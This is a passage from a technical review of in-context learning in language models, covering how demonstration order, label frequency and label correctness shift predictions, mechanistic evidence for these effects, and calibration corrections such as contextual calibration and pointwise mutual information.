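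No comparison with identical runs exists for the order or placement of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues treat answers at temperature 0 as fully repeatable, which would make the comparison unnecessary. But some noise may remain, because they reached the models through a gateway that chose which provider handled each request, and several models generated hidden reasoning before their one-digit answer. The effect of order is clearest for Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of its 200 ratings changed between two identical runs, even at temperature 0.7, so noise can hardly explain why 36 of them changed with the order. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16% of its ratings between identical runs, and comparing several runs would raise that figure. If temperature 0 did not remove this noise, it could account for much of the 30.5% of ratings that changed with the order.

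When the demonstrations came after the query, the prompt gave the review to be rated, left its label blank, and then listed 25 labelled reviews. Because the prompt ended on a completed example, a model had to work out that it should go back and label the first review. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 26 points in this arrangement, and some of its 61.5% flip rate may reflect confusion about which review to rate. Few people would write such a prompt by accident, so the order figures are a better guide to ordinary use.

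A five-point scale also produces more close calls than a choice between two labels, so offsets should flip more answers on it. When Wang and colleagues merged the five classes into two and removed the neutral reviews, the smaller Qwen3-8B's flip rate between mixed and sorted demonstrations fell by 47 percentage points for one direction of sorting and 36 for the other. The rates in the table therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for yes-or-no decisions.

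Other details of the prompt also changed the flip rate. When Wang and colleagues replaced the colon after "Sentence" and "Label" with a space or a tab, Qwen3-8B's flip rate between the mixed order and the positive-to-negative order rose by 11 to 16 points. Letting the model reason before answering lowered its flip rate from changes in order by about 9 points for one direction of sorting and 2 for the other, and its flip rate from changes in placement by 18 to 21 points. Order sensitivity therefore depends on the model, prompt and task together, so a single figure for a model can be misleading.

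Research on models' internal mechanisms suggests why newer models show less consistent recency bias than GPT-3 did. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes components in small open models that favour later demonstrations. Other things being equal, the last position gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first (a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 on a logarithmic scale). Other components, which the paper calls brakes, counteract this preference. With twelve demonstrations, the two effects roughly cancel, and shuffling the demonstrations does not change the average margin between answers. Particular orders could still help or hurt, and prompts did have a stronger effect when a relevant demonstration was close to the query.

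### Does adding examples help?

Lu and colleagues found that giving GPT-2 more demonstrations raised its accuracy, but the spread in accuracy between different orders stayed high and sometimes grew. Prompts at the time could hold a few dozen examples at most. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) used models that could take in thousands, and found that randomly shuffling the examples affected performance less in long prompts than in short ones. Grouping all the examples of one label together still hurt performance.

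That exception helps explain an apparently conflicting result from Wang and colleagues, who found fewer flips with fewer demonstrations in tests on Qwen3-8B. Cutting the examples from five per class to one reduced order flips by 17 points for one direction of sorting and 7 for the other. But their sorted orders grouped the examples by class, an arrangement that Bertsch and colleagues found harmful and that a random shuffle of 25 examples almost never produces. Wang and colleagues also counted changed answers, used at most 25 demonstrations and tested a small model. With a long prompt, a model can perform steadily when the examples are shuffled and still do worse when they are sorted by label, as examples exported from a database often are.

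On tasks that need several steps of reasoning, order seems to matter more as demonstrations are added. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations that included the full working as well as the answer (chain of thought). They ran the same demonstrations, up to 128 of them, in five random orders and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. It stayed low on classification, but on mathematics and questions about detective stories it grew with the number of demonstrations, both in a model trained to reason before answering and in one without that training.

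Their explanation is that the model builds up a method from worked solutions, so it matters whether each solution prepares for the next, whereas it only looks up labels, which can appear anywhere. To test whether the model uses the worked solutions at all, they replaced every solution in a set of geometry problems with the same irrelevant one, but kept the questions and answers. This made almost no difference with 16 demonstrations, but with 128 it lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 73.1% to 70.6%. The drop supports the claim that long prompts teach a method, though it is small and doesn't show that this is why order matters.

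Prompt length is an alternative explanation, because the study didn't separate the effects of length and task type. A worked geometry solution can be about 30 times as long as a labelled banking question from the classification task, so 128 solutions make a far longer prompt than 128 questions.

The growth is also less regular than the main result suggests. Chung and colleagues repeated the experiment with new demonstrations, and these were the standard deviations, in percentage points:

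| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

Only Qwen2.5-14B shows a steady rise. Five orders are too few to measure a standard deviation well. Assuming a normal distribution, the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, and the differences along most rows fall within that margin. The safer reading is that more worked examples do not make a model less sensitive to example order on reasoning tasks, although more labelled examples do on classification.

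Llama-3.1-8B, in the last row, was by far the least steady model, and it solved only 22 to 33% of the problems. When Chung and colleagues used its own solutions as demonstrations, all of them with wrong final answers, accuracy rose to about 36% and the standard deviation fell to between 0.7 and 1.6 points. Order seems to matter most when the model struggles to follow the demonstrations.

Order affected a much stronger model too. Chung and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same worked solutions in two orders, one that moved smoothly from each solution to the next and one with abrupt changes of direction, as judged from numerical representations of the texts. With 16 geometry demonstrations, accuracy was 80.4% for the smooth order and 72.7% for the abrupt one. With 128, it was 75.1% and 74.5%, so adding examples nearly removed the gap. On number theory, the smooth order scored two to three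 points higher throughout. The two orders were chosen to contrast, not drawn at random, but the geometry result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that order matters more as examples accumulate.

### The order of other things in the prompt

Tests of newer models now focus mostly on parts of the prompt other than demonstrations. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) audits 18 models that handle both images and text, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its main tests reorder material such as images and passages of evidence, and an appendix covers the order of demonstrations.

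In November 2026, Liu and colleagues tested ten decision models for position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in a list. Decision models take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option in one step. Developers use them to route customer requests or pick an agent's next tool. Liu and colleagues measured both average accuracy and worst-case accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every order tested. On difficult knowledge questions, worst-case accuracy was 13.5 to 64.2% below the average, depending on the model.

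The loss grew with the length of the list. On a task of identifying what a customer wants, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in the worst case with four options, but only 44.2% with 151. Part of that drop comes from the measure, because Liu and colleagues tested as many orders as there were options. A model with an independent 99% chance of answering a question correctly under each order would be right under all 4 orders 96% of the time, but under all 151 only 22% of the time. Pairwise flip rates don't have this problem, and they also show a serious effect on web tasks with several steps. By the tenth step, nine of the ten models had more than a 50% chance of taking a different path when the options came in a different order.

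## What examples teach the model, and when a shift is an error

A demonstration can teach a model the format of the answer, the allowed labels, the kind of text to expect, and the mapping from inputs to labels. The labels in a prompt can also show how common each answer is. Leaning towards the more common label may therefore be a sensible inference or a mistake, depending on what the model takes from the demonstrations and how they were chosen.

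### Random labels

Early experiments suggested that the mapping from inputs to labels hardly matters. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced every demonstration's label with a random one, so a positive review might be labeled "Negative". They used 16 demonstrations and tested six models with 0.8 to 175 billion parameters. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. In most cases, models still scored much higher with randomly labeled demonstrations than with no demonstrations.

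They then changed the other elements one at a time. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label, but by at most 2 when the model instead scored how probable the input was given each label. Showing only inputs or only labels worked about as badly as showing nothing, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned the mapping from inputs to labels in pre-training, their initial training on large amounts of text, and that the demonstrations mainly showed them the format, the labels and the topic.

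However, averages hid a lot of variation. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) varied the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the results. Accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. On a two-label task, where random labels are right half the time, that implies a loss of about 15 points from random labels and 31 from entirely wrong ones. Across datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to about 0.8, with the steepest on a hate speech dataset. The flattest slopes came from tasks where the model hardly beat guessing even with correct labels, so wrong labels could do little harm.

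Accuracy is also an insensitive measure. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probability that models assigned to the correct label. With random labels, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's average log probability for the correct label fell by 0.51 on film reviews, which means that the label's typical probability was about 40% lower. A drop of that size can leave most answers unchanged. They also pointed out that Min and colleagues had mostly used small models and never more than 16 demonstrations in their main tests, whereas the effect of random labels grows with model size and the number of demonstrations.

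Kossen and colleagues tested whether models can learn a mapping they have never seen, using private messages between two of the paper's authors. The models had to identify who wrote each message. They could not have learned from their training how these two people write to each other, yet all but one did better than chance.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to reconcile these results. It distinguishes task recognition, where demonstrations help the model identify a task it has already learned, from task learning, where the model learns a new mapping from inputs to labels. Recognition works without correct labels and does not improve with larger models or more demonstrations, while learning improves with both. Small models with 16 demonstrations would then rely mostly on recognition, as Min and colleagues found.

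How much the mapping matters still depends on the task in newer systems. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels among audio clips for two models that accept sound. Both models followed the answer format as well as before. Their transcriptions got noticeably worse, but their recognition of emotions in speech did not.

### Flipped labels

Unlike random labels, which carry no information about the mapping, flipped labels consistently teach the wrong one. If every good review is labeled "Negative" and every bad one "Positive", a model that follows the demonstrations should score far below 50% against the true labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues ran this test with 16 demonstrations per label in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed all its original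 answers, so it followed the flipped labels most of the time. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) concluded that the ability to override the ordinary meaning of labels emerges with size, and that training models to follow instructions weakens it. When the labels in the examples were flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, which means it often followed the flipped labels. The accuracy of its instruction-trained version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) partly restored the ability by training models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. The models then followed flipped labels better, although this training had not included any.

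Later results suggest a less sharp divide between small and large models. Kossen and colleagues found that models with as few as 7 billion parameters changed their predictions when the labels were flipped. Large models scored well above chance on the flipped task, but they stayed less certain than with normal labels, and adding demonstrations stopped helping. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters gained from flipped demonstrations on some tasks, though this falls short of reliably reversing the labels.

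Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, argues the opposite, that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot override label meanings. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are more useful. With eight flipped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.5% to 47.4%. The prompt also told the model to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, so a model that ignored the demonstrations was still following an instruction.

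An offset cannot produce a true reversal, which requires a negative scaling factor. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost its ability to distinguish good reviews from bad, or an offset may have pushed nearly all its answers to one label.

### Identical and nonsense labels

Demonstrations can lower accuracy much more when they all carry the same label than when their labels are random. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave eight demonstrations labelled "cat" to six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction training, then asked about descriptions of dogs, such as "barks, fetches sticks". Accuracy was between 0 and 12%, compared with 51 to 86% when the demonstrations had balanced labels.

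Liu then replaced the labels with a mix of five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu takes this as evidence that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers, and that their reasoning isn't Bayesian, since nonsense labels should be uninformative.

The second conclusion doesn't follow, because someone who has seen eight answers, all nonsense words from a set of five, has good reason to expect another. Although the labels contain no information about animals, they are strong evidence of the next answer's format. Models can also give substantial probability to a label missing from the demonstrations. When Liu used four real animals as the possible labels and left "dog" out of the demonstrations, two of three models still gave "dog" average probabilities of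 35% and 41% for descriptions of dogs.

### When label frequency is evidence

Suppose someone draws four reviews at random from a large collection and puts them in a prompt, and three turn out to be positive. The labels are then evidence about the base rate, which is the share of positive reviews in the collection. If every base rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), Bayes' rule gives an expected base rate of

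(3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 2/3

The general rule is to add 1 to each label's count before calculating its share. A probability of 2/3 means odds of 2 to 1, or log-odds of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A model that shifts towards "Positive" by 0.69 is then using its evidence correctly.

An offset of about this size changed the answer for the invented review "Fine, but I checked my watch twice" from "Negative" to "Positive", with a probability of 57%. If the signal accurately measures the review's own evidence and the review comes from the same collection, "Positive" is the better guess. A correction that removes every shift would then discard the information in the offset and change the answer back to "Negative", which would be wrong 57% of the time.

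The calculation no longer applies if the prompt writer picks the demonstrations by hand. A writer who wants balance would choose two positive and two negative reviews whether 50% or 90% of the collection was positive. Three positive reviews chosen because they are instructive don't justify a lean toward positive either. The prompt can be identical whether the demonstrations were sampled or hand-picked, so the model may be unable to determine which offset is right, although the person who chose them can. The same issue affects corrections based on a batch of real queries if the batch has unequal classes.

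Most tests of label bias use equal numbers of each class, so they count any shift towards one label as an error, even a shift that would be justified if the prompt's examples were a fair sample. Other shifts would not be justified even then. GPT-3's recency bias pushed it towards "Negative" after three positive reviews followed by a negative one, although a fair sample with those labels would favour "Positive".

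Calibration can also usefully reduce a model's dependence on labels. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* found that contextual calibration generally raised accuracy with correct demonstrations and made models less sensitive to wrong ones. One possible reason is that wrong labels do some of their harm through an offset, which calibration can remove. This result does not show how much harm calibration does when the base rate really is uneven.

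### When order is evidence

Examples are exchangeable if every order of the same examples is equally probable, as with random draws from one collection. Order then never matters to a correct inference. For two demonstrations A and B,

p(label | A, B, query) = p(A, B, query, label) / p(A, B, query)

Swapping A and B changes neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction, so it can't change the answer. The same is true for any number of examples. If the examples are exchangeable, any effect of their order on the answer is an error, even when it raises accuracy.

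Liu's experiment with animals contains an error of this kind. Eight "cat" labels in a row might suggest that the answer is always "cat", whatever the description. A single demonstration labelled "dog" rules that out, wherever it appears. Yet adding one raised accuracy on dogs from 0 to 100% when Liu put it last and had no effect when it came first.

The order of examples can carry information. Reviews in date order may reflect changing tastes, and a prompt may move from one task to another. Kossen and colleagues switched the labeling rule partway through a prompt, from normal to flipped labels or the reverse, and compared these prompts with ones that alternated between the two. After equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, the models mostly followed whichever rule had come last. They count this as a departure from ideal learning, which would treat all the examples equally. But a long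 run of one rule followed by a long run of the other is good evidence that the rule has changed, so a careful reader would also give more weight to the recent examples.

Models can also give old examples too much weight. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the values of linear and quadratic functions. When a prompt switched from linear to quadratic examples, the linear examples still made the predictions less accurate, and having more of them made the predictions worse. Adding quadratic examples helped, with diminishing returns. None of the training sequences contained a switch, so discarding old examples would not have improved the models' predictions during training.

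### How order reaches the answer

Attention lets a model use information from one token when it processes another. In models that write from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model therefore processes the first demonstration without access to the others, and the last one with access to all of them. Swapping two demonstrations changes what the model computes from the first altered token onwards. This design doesn't make the answer independent of order, so the model would have to learn during training to cancel out these differences.

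In *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2025) traced this effect to the model's last step. They put five demonstrations in all 120 possible orders and recorded the final-layer embedding of the last token, which is the list of numbers from which the model computes its next word. The embeddings tended to cluster by which demonstration came first and, less strongly, by which came last. Prompts in different clusters are more likely to get different answers.

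In the pretrained models this evidence is correlational. Clusters show that order leaves a trace, but not which part of the network causes it or whether it acts as an offset. Pham and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions and with unlimited layers, left-to-right attention makes prompts with the same first token converge. Taken literally, this means two prompts that begin with the same word would end up identical even if they contained different questions, so the proof describes a tendency that working models must partly counteract.

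Their causal evidence comes from small transformers that they trained from scratch, with and without the left-to-right restriction. The first tokens had an unusually strong influence on the final embedding only in the models with the restriction. The influence of the last tokens also depended on how the model encoded position. But the test inputs were strings of random words, so the experiment doesn't show that the restriction changes answers in few-shot prompts.

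Left-to-right attention can't be the only cause of order sensitivity, because the diffusion model iLLaDA doesn't use it and is still sensitive to order. In Guo and Yuan's experiments, iLLaDA's bias shifted from "ancient" to "modern" when the "modern" demonstrations were grouped at the end.

### Attention heads that copy labels

Attention runs in many parallel units called heads, and some of them seem to read labels from the demonstrations. According to *Label Words are Anchors* (2023), label words collect information about their demonstrations in a model's early layers, and later layers use those words to make the prediction. The paper supports this with scores that track the flow of information, but these scores alone show only correlation.

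*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) proposes that the last token attends to each demonstration's label according to how similar the demonstration is to the query. This would produce majority label bias almost automatically. If four demonstrations are equally similar and three are positive, the "Positive" labels together get 75% of this attention, whether the labels are a fair sample or a hand-picked set. When the researchers removed a demonstration labelled "foo" from prompts for Llama and GPT-J, attention to the "foo" labels fell and attention to the "bar" labels rose. This shows that the prompt changes the attention, but leaves open whether that affects the answer.

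*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) tested that second step by switching off induction heads, which find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and copy what followed it. Removing them normally hurt accuracy more than removing previous-token heads, but it hurt less when none of the four demonstrations had the query's correct label. This is causal evidence that induction heads contribute to correct answers, and that they contribute most when there is a correct label to copy.

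Liu used a different intervention, activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. After eight examples labeled "cat", the 1-billion-parameter Pythia gave "dog" an average probability of 4.8%. When Liu copied in the attention outputs of three of its 16 layers from a run with balanced labels, the probability rose to 43.1%, close to the balanced run's 44.3%. Copying the outputs of four of the model's 128 heads closed 88% of the gap. However, switching off the heads that contributed most to "cat" did not help and damaged performance on balanced prompts. Copying a few heads can thus correct most of the error, but none of the heads tested is solely responsible for it.

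### Where in the network the bias appears

The logit lens estimates what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer, by applying the final conversion into word scores to that layer. With Llama-3.2-1B and eight "cat" labels in the prompt, Liu found that "dog" scored higher than "cat" for nearly every description in layers 9 to 11, but for none by layer 14. Liu interprets this as the model working out the right answer and then overwriting it.

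The evidence for the first half of that claim is weak. All the test descriptions were of dogs, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" regardless of the description would give the same result. With balanced labels, the share also dropped in the upper layers, from nearly 100% to 49%, so the identical labels can't account for all of the decline.

Guo and Yuan used the logit lens to study label collapse, with eight demonstrations in alternating order. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log-odds between the two label words stayed near zero through the middle layers and reached large peaks only in layers 29 to 32 of 32. In the diffusion model LLaDA, several label pairs already had a large gap before the first layer, which suggests a bias in how the model represents the words.

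These measurements are correlational too. Near-zero log-odds in a middle layer may mean that the model has not yet chosen a label, or that it stores the choice in a form the lens can't decode. Such values don't necessarily conflict with Liu's results, since log-odds can be tiny and still favour the correct word. Guo and Yuan's only causal test subtracts a shared offset from the output scores, so it can't locate the layer where the shift begins.

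## Correcting with a content-free input

Contextual calibration (Zhao et al.) estimates the offset by giving the model a content-free input, such as "N/A", in place of a real query. If this input contains no evidence for any label, the model's bias toward some labels must come from the context. The method needs no labelled data beyond the demonstrations in the prompt, and it leaves the model unchanged.

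### The procedure

1. Keep the instruction, the demonstrations and their order as they are, and put "N/A" in place of the query. Record the probability of each label word, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.
2. Do the same with the string "[MASK]" and with an empty string, and average the three sets of probabilities.
3. For every real query, divide each label's probability by that label's average from step 2.
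4. Choose the label with the largest result.

Changing the demonstrations, their order or the template means repeating the first two steps. For a fixed prompt, the correction requires three extra runs of the model, no matter how many queries follow.

In the earlier example with two short film reviews, "N/A" scored 61.8% "Positive" and so 38.2% "Negative". Suppose the other two dummies give the same figures, and a new review scores 58% "Positive". Uncorrected, the answer is "Positive". The correction gives

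Positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.939
Negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.099

and the answer becomes "Negative". The two results are no longer probabilities, but rescaling them to sum to one gives 46% and 54%.

In log-odds, the same correction is a subtraction. The review has log-odds of ln(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.323 and the dummy input "N/A" has ln(0.618 / 0.382) = 0.481, so the corrected value is 0.323 − 0.481 = −0.158. The review looked positive only because the context biased the model toward "positive", a label it favored even more for "N/A".

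Writing out the signal and the offset shows what the method assumes:

corrected log-odds = [signal(query) + offset] − [signal(dummy) + offset] = signal(query) − signal(dummy)

The correction cancels the offset, whatever its size or cause, provided the context affects the dummy and the query equally. If the dummy has a signal of its own, however, the correction replaces the old offset with a new one. Most objections to the method concern whether the dummy's signal is zero.

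### Dividing or subtracting

Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the dummy's probabilities instead of dividing by them. With two labels whose probabilities sum to one, both methods give the same answers. Let p be the query's probability of "Positive" and c the dummy's. Dividing gives "Positive" when p / c > (1 − p) / (1 − c), and subtracting gives it when p − c > (1 − p) − (1 − c). Both conditions simplify to p > c, so the correction only moves the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to c, which is 61.8% in this case.

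With three or more labels, the rules can disagree, as in this invented case:

| Label | Dummy | Query | Query ÷ dummy | Query − dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 1.23 | +0.07 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.30 | +0.03 |

Division gives C and subtraction gives B. Division measures proportional change, so a rare label can be chosen even if its probability rises only slightly in absolute terms. Division also matches the split into signal and offset, because dividing probabilities shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount.

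Division and subtraction can also disagree on two labels if the probabilities aren't rescaled first. Suppose the model assigns "Positive" 0.309 and "Negative" 0.191 on the dummy input, but only 0.070 and 0.030 on a query, where other words take the remaining probability. Division yields 0.227 for "Positive" and 0.157 for "Negative", so it chooses "Positive". Subtraction yields −0.239 and −0.161, so it chooses "Negative", even though the ratio of "Positive" to "Negative" is higher on the query than on the dummy input. Zhou and colleagues describe the difference geometrically. On a plot of one label's score against the other's, division rotates the boundary between the two answers around the origin, and subtraction shifts it sideways.

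Zhao and colleagues found division more accurate for classification and subtraction more accurate when the model had to generate an answer. For generation, the correction covered all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Division is risky there, probably because a token with almost no probability under the dummy input can get the highest corrected score if the real input makes it only slightly more probable. They corrected only the first token of each answer, which worked because the rest of the answer was usually predictable from it. Longer free-form output is harder to calibrate because, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, calibration usually compares a known set of candidate labels, and a task such as converting text from one format to another has no such set.

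### Results on GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three sizes of GPT-3, with up to eight demonstrations. For each task they drew five random sets of demonstrations, in arbitrary order and without balancing the labels. They reported gains of up to 30 percentage points, though two of their gains on DBPedia, the task with 14 encyclopedia topics, were larger. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for some of the best and worst results.

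| Task | Model size (parameters) | Demonstrations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 175 billion | 4 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 175 billion | 0 | 22.0 | 59.7 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 2.7 billion | 1 | 25.9 | 61.6 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 175 billion | 8 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Fact retrieval (LAMA) | 175 billion | 8 | 63.8 | 63.6 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 175 billion | 8 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
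| Flight departure dates (ATIS) | 13 billion | 1 | 97.9 | 95.5 |

On AGNews with four demonstrations, the correction also reduced the standard deviation across the five sets from 10.9 points to 1.3. Much of the apparent difference between good and bad demonstrations on that task was therefore a difference in offset. With no demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model with the correction beat the largest one without it by 19.3 points.

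Two of the cases without a gain, film reviews and departure dates, had little room for one. RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another, had more room, since the largest GPT-3 got a third or more of the answers wrong. The correction still changed accuracy by less than two points, whatever the number of demonstrations. Either the model ranked the pairs poorly, which no offset correction can fix, or the content-free input gave a bad estimate of the offset.

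To test the estimate, Zhao and colleagues compared contextual calibration with an "oracle" that used labelled data to find the best weight for each label. On AGNews, calibration came close to the oracle without using labelled data. But AGNews is a favourable test, because Zhao and colleagues chose to average three dummy strings based on accuracy on that dataset, then used the same approach for the other tasks.

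The choice of string clearly affected accuracy. With no demonstrations, AGNews accuracy was 48.5% without correction, 57.3% with "abc" as the dummy input, 64.5% with "N/A" and 66.5% with the average of three strings. On film reviews with one demonstration, "abc" reached 77.5% and "N/A" 74.2%. Every string tested beat no correction on both tasks. However, the estimated offset varied with the string even though the context stayed the same, so at least some of these strings must carry a signal of their own.

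### Pointwise mutual information

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar correction for a different problem. In many multiple-choice tests the options can be any text, and a language model divides its probability among all the ways of saying the same thing. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the first option is written "U.S. of A." instead, GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability, because hardly anyone uses that wording.

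The remedy is to measure how much the question raises an answer's probability. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of P(answer | question) / P(answer). Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave erratic estimates of P(answer) with nothing in front of the answer, so they kept a short piece of the template, such as "the answer is:" or, for questions about causes, "because". The score becomes

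score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | short piece of template)

As an invented example, suppose "Canada" has a probability of 0.02 after the full question and 0.01 after "the answer is:", while "U.S. of A." has 0.001 and 0.0001. The question doubles the probability of "Canada" but multiplies that of "U.S. of A." by ten, so the correction selects "U.S. of A."

This method also divides by the score from a content-free input, in this case the end of the template without the question. With a fixed set of labels, the correction is a fixed offset. When the options change from question to question, each option needs its own baseline, but that baseline still doesn't depend on the question.

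Without demonstrations, this score was the best or tied for best on 62.5% of the datasets for the largest GPT-3 and on 87% for the 2.7-billion-parameter version. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. It also beat contextual calibration in most comparisons, but Holtzman and colleagues took the contextual calibration figures from Zhao's paper, and the two groups' uncorrected results show that their prompts differed. On AGNews, the largest GPT-3 reached 75.4% accuracy with Holtzman's prompt and no correction, compared with 73.9% with Zhao's prompt and contextual calibration. Dividing by the baseline lowered Holtzman's result to 74.7%. A large gain from calibration can therefore partly reflect a poor starting prompt.

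Holtzman and colleagues tested their explanation on COPA, where the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. They removed the competition between wordings by reversing each item, so that the model scored the same sentence after two different openings. All the scoring rules then reached the same accuracy. They had to, because dividing by the baseline of a single fixed sentence cannot change which opening wins, so the agreement does not support the explanation as Holtzman and colleagues claim. A better test is whether plain probability becomes more accurate without the competition. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.0% on the largest GPT-2 but fell from 85.2% to 83.6% on the largest GPT-3, so competition between wordings explains at most some of plain probability's errors.

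The score also lowers accuracy on some tests. On ARC Easy, another set of school science questions, the largest GPT-3's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many of the correct answers are stock phrases that are probable even without the question. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%, apparently because many wrong continuations are odd in themselves. In both tests, an answer's prior probability was useful evidence, and dividing by it removed that evidence.

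### Random words from the task

Neither "N/A" nor a cut-off template resembles a real query, so neither can pick up domain-label bias, the lean that comes from the vocabulary of the texts themselves. Fei and colleagues designed domain-context calibration to include it. They pool the words of the unlabelled texts, draw as many at random as an average text contains, and put this jumble in place of the query. They repeat this M times and average:

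P̄(label) = (1/M) × [P(label | jumble 1, context) + … + P(label | jumble M, context)]

The prediction for each real query is then the label with the largest P(label | query, context) / P̄(label). P̄(label) was estimated from 20 jumbles, and a pool of 50 unlabelled texts was enough for a stable estimate.

They report average gains of 20% for GPT-J on 24 datasets and 18% for the largest GPT-3 on a subset of them, with gains of up to 37% where domain-label bias was strong. The measure is macro-F1, which scores each label separately for missed cases and false alarms and then averages, so a model can't do well by giving one label to everything. These are average macro-F1 scores, out of 100, on three tweet tasks with strong domain-label bias:

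| Model | Demonstrations | No correction | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002, with an instruction | 8 | 64.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |

Contextual calibration made the model's choices much worse when the prompt had no demonstrations. "N/A" gave a poor estimate of the bias that real tweets cause, so the correction removed the wrong amount.

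Fei and colleagues then changed one thing at a time on GPT-J. A single random English word worked better than "N/A", longer strings of words worked better still, and words from the task's own texts brought a further large improvement. On three sentiment datasets, calibrating with "N/A" left GPT-J leaning towards "positive", and a longer run of "N/A" increased the lean. By the formula above, this leftover lean means that "N/A" has a negative signal of its own, which is plausible because people use the abbreviation when something is missing.

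The correction also changed which label words worked best. On the hate speech task, GPT-J initially did better with "favor" and "against" or with the letters X and Y than with "neutral" and "hate", but "neutral" and "hate" did best after the correction. Descriptive label words may be worth keeping if the correction can remove the bias they introduce.

Correcting with random words also relies on the assumption that words drawn at random from all the texts favour no label. If most of the reviews are positive, the random words will probably favour the positive label too, and the correction will remove a justified bias toward it.

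### Newer models

Guo and Yuan's 45 collapsed cases directly test whether a content-free input can be used to estimate the right offset, because subtracting one fixed offset had restored an even mix of labels in each case. Using offsets estimated from content-free inputs, Guo and Yuan found that contextual calibration repaired only 16 of the 45 cases, and a variant of pointwise mutual information only four.

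The correction's success depended largely on how much of the offset the dummy captured. If a model's log-odds average −6 on real queries but are only −2 on the dummy, subtracting −2 leaves an average of −4, and nearly every answer stays the same. Among the most severe collapses, Guo and Yuan found that the correction repaired none of the 18 cases where the dummy accounted for less than 55% of the average log-odds. It worked in four cases out of five where the dummy accounted for at least 80%. Contextual calibration also failed in their follow-up experiment with four labels.

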